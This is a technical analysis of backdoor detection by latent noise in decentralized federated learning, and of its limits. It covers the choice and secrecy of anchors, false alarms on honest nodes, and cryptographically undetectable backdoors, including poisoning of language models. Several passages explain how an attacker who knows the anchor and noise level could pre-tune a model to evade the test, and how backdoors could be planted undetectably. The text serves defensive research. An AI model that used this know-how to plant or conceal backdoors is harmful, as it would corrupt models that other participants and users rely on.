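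Setting each neuron's noise level from its typical size on clean data can make the test miss backdoors. Gu and colleagues found backdoor neurons that were inactive on clean inputs. Such neurons would get no noise, so the test would ignore the features most likely to belong to a backdoor. The defender can avoid this by setting each neuron's noise level from the length of its incoming weights multiplied by the typical length of the layer's inputs. This number also grows in proportion when someone rescales the neuron, but it is positive even if the neuron never fires on clean data.

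Averaging makes large differences in scale less likely in federated learning. If one node's last two layers are U and V and another's are 10U and V/10, the two models make the same predictions, but their average has layers 5.5U and 0.55V. Ignoring biases, its logits are about three times too large. Honest nodes that average repeatedly therefore keep their features on similar scales, and a node with a very different scale would disrupt its neighbours' models. A factor of 2 makes the averaged logits only 12.5% too large, but it still cuts the rescaled model's average divergence to about a quarter of the original's. Averaging doesn't protect someone who downloads a single finished model, so they should always use relative noise.

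### The choice and secrecy of the anchor

The score can miss a change in the head when the model classifies the anchor confidently. Suppose planting a backdoor doubles the length of the weight difference between the leading class and the target class, from 1 to 2. At σ = 0.5 and κ = 5, the score falls from 0.86 to 0.57 if the model is undecided between those two classes on the anchor, but only from 0.999 to 0.997 if it gives the leading class 99.9% and the target class 0.1%. An audit with 16 draws could not reliably detect such a small difference.

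Using only anchors near the models' decision boundaries would make the test more sensitive to backdoors, but also to harmless differences. Also, no single anchor can be close to the boundary of every possible target class.

The location of the anchor matters too. In Pan and Tang's text test, the attacker relabels triggered sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts as "background" and leaves the other categories alone. The model's response to a sentence about a fox may reveal little about how training changed its response to conclusions.

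A fixed anchor also weakens the secrecy the method depends on. Pan and Tang criticize earlier defences for using fixed measurements, because an attacker who knows the measurement can train a model to do well on it. They expect that keeping their own exact test inputs and settings private will make targeted evasion practically impossible. But their paper prints the beginning of the anchor sentence and the noise level of the text test, and their code is public. The image test's standardized Gaussian tensor is a little harder to predict if each node draws its own, but anyone can draw tensors from the same distribution.

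An attacker who knows the anchor and σ can estimate a model's score before sending the model, even if the defender draws fresh noise. The score estimates an average over the noise, and that average depends only on the model, the anchor and σ. The attacker can also use more draws than the defender does.

A better approach is to use many private anchors from real data. Pan and Tang's nodes already run each neighbour's model on 16 real inputs to calculate activation kurtosis, and the same inputs could serve as anchors. In the image test, 16 draws for each of 16 anchors would require 256 passes through the head, which take very little computation. The text test would need 128 passes instead of eight, each through nearly the whole Transformer, so a node might use fewer draws per anchor.

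The anchors should cover all the classes. If a backdoor affects the model's response only near one of 43 equally common classes, 16 randomly chosen images have a 31% chance of including one from that class. With five classes, the chance is 97%. A node can avoid this problem by taking one image from each class, if it has examples of them all. It should also look at the scores for each class separately, because an average over 43 classes would dilute an unusual result for one of them.

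The node should choose new anchors each round, but use the same ones for all the neighbours it compares in that round. An attacker has data for the same task, so it can still guess what the anchors look like. But to pass, it would have to make the model respond normally across the whole range of real inputs, instead of preparing for one known sentence.

### False alarms from unusual data and training

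Real anchors have their own drawback, because they come from the auditing node's data, which may be unfamiliar to an honest neighbour. Suppose four neighbours give the leading class about 90% on an anchor and score 0.93, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.95. A fifth has seen few similar examples and is undecided, so it scores 0.86 even though its head has the same weights. The median is 0.94 and the MAD is 0.01, so the fifth neighbour is 8 MADs from the median. The latent-noise score alone then reduces its reward to 0.0003.

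Pan and Tang acknowledge that when nodes' data differ enough, the statistical variation among honest models becomes indistinguishable from an attack, and their metrics may penalize a node for having unusual data. They don't say how different the data have to be. The risk is greatest where federated learning is most useful, because a node with rare data can provide information that its neighbours can't get from each other.

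Pan and Tang's method gives rarely audited neighbours a better chance of selection, so that it never ignores one permanently. A node that had a temporary problem gets a new chance this way, but a node whose data remain unusual will get another low score at each audit.

Excluding honest neighbours also slows learning across the network, because it removes links through which the models mix. In Pan and Tang's convergence analysis, one term of the error bound is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when models mix more slowly. If exclusions raise ρ from 0.5 to 0.9, that term becomes 25 times as large.

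The defender can avoid some of these false alarms by correcting for confidence. For a linear head and small noise, this means dividing the average divergence by σ²/2 times the sum of p_j p_k over all pairs of classes. The result is a weighted average of the squared distances between the classes' weight rows. In the example with five neighbours, the corrected values would be nearly equal, because the models differ only in confidence. The correction is less reliable when noise is large or when the model is almost certain, since a few rare draws then determine most of the average.

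Training settings can cause false alarms even when the data are the same. Khilar's weight-based detector, for example, flagged clean models trained at a lower learning rate. Its original false-positive rate didn't reveal this problem because it was measured only on models trained with one set of settings. Rescaling the weight changes removed the false alarms and also lowered the score of a model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

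The same kind of difference probably affects latent-noise scores, although nobody has published a test. If a higher learning rate makes the differences between a head's weight rows 20% longer, the average divergence on an undecided anchor rises by about 44%, and the score falls from 0.86 to 0.81. Setting σ relative to the features removes this effect only if the features have shrunk correspondingly. The defender therefore needs clean reference models trained with a range of learning rates, training lengths and amounts of data. Some should be only partly trained, because Erichson and colleagues found that early in training a clean network can respond to pixel noise much like a backdoored one.

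A correction can also remove the signal. Khilar tried a different correction to improve a related method, which names a word or word fragment from the trigger. The correction divided the score at each place in the network by the highest score a clean model produced there. The method succeeded on all eight ordinary backdoors in the test before this change, but on only three afterwards. The parts of the network that changed most during fine-tuning had both the highest clean scores and the strongest traces of the trigger, so the division reduced the signal along with the noise. The highest clean scores were also poor estimates, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same place.

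This is a reason to correct latent-noise scores for feature size and confidence, which can vary for harmless reasons, and to check every correction on models with known backdoors. It is also a reason not to exclude a neighbour on the score alone. A node could instead run a slower test, such as trigger inversion, on the few models with unusual scores.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

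Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model's parameters, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the model's size. The latent-noise score is efficient in this sense, so its distribution must be practically the same for these backdoored models as for clean ones. Better anchors, more draws, a different σ or combining the score with other efficient tests cannot change that. The later result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* covers a large class of deep networks and holds even if the defender has unlimited computing power.

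These results do not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can be undetectable to someone with full access to the parameters only for particular kinds of network, such as one with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Their attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers it uses. An attacker who only poisons training data has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think such attacks would probably be detectable, because existing defences can find statistical traces of them.

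*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason to separate the two cases. It studies attacks in which the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure then has to learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

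Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. For the first rule, the key was a single position in the input, and the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. The second rule's key made it as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, and both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance.

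This result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone vetting an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have. The result therefore does not show that a noise test will find ordinary backdoors. A backdoor planted through poisoned labels can be reconstructible in principle and still have an ordinary latent-noise score.

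Decentralized federated learning does not automatically restrict attackers to poisoned labels. A malicious node sends its neighbours finished parameters, and they cannot see how it produced them. Pan and Tang's attackers used poisoned examples, but the protocol would accept parameters made any other way.

For backdoors that no test can detect, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest other defences. One is to require proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. Such proofs currently take much more computation than the training itself. They also would not rule out an ordinary backdoor in a federated network, because a node could run the procedure correctly on private data with poisoned labels. Another defence is to train the model a little further on clean data, but they showed that some of their backdoors survive this.
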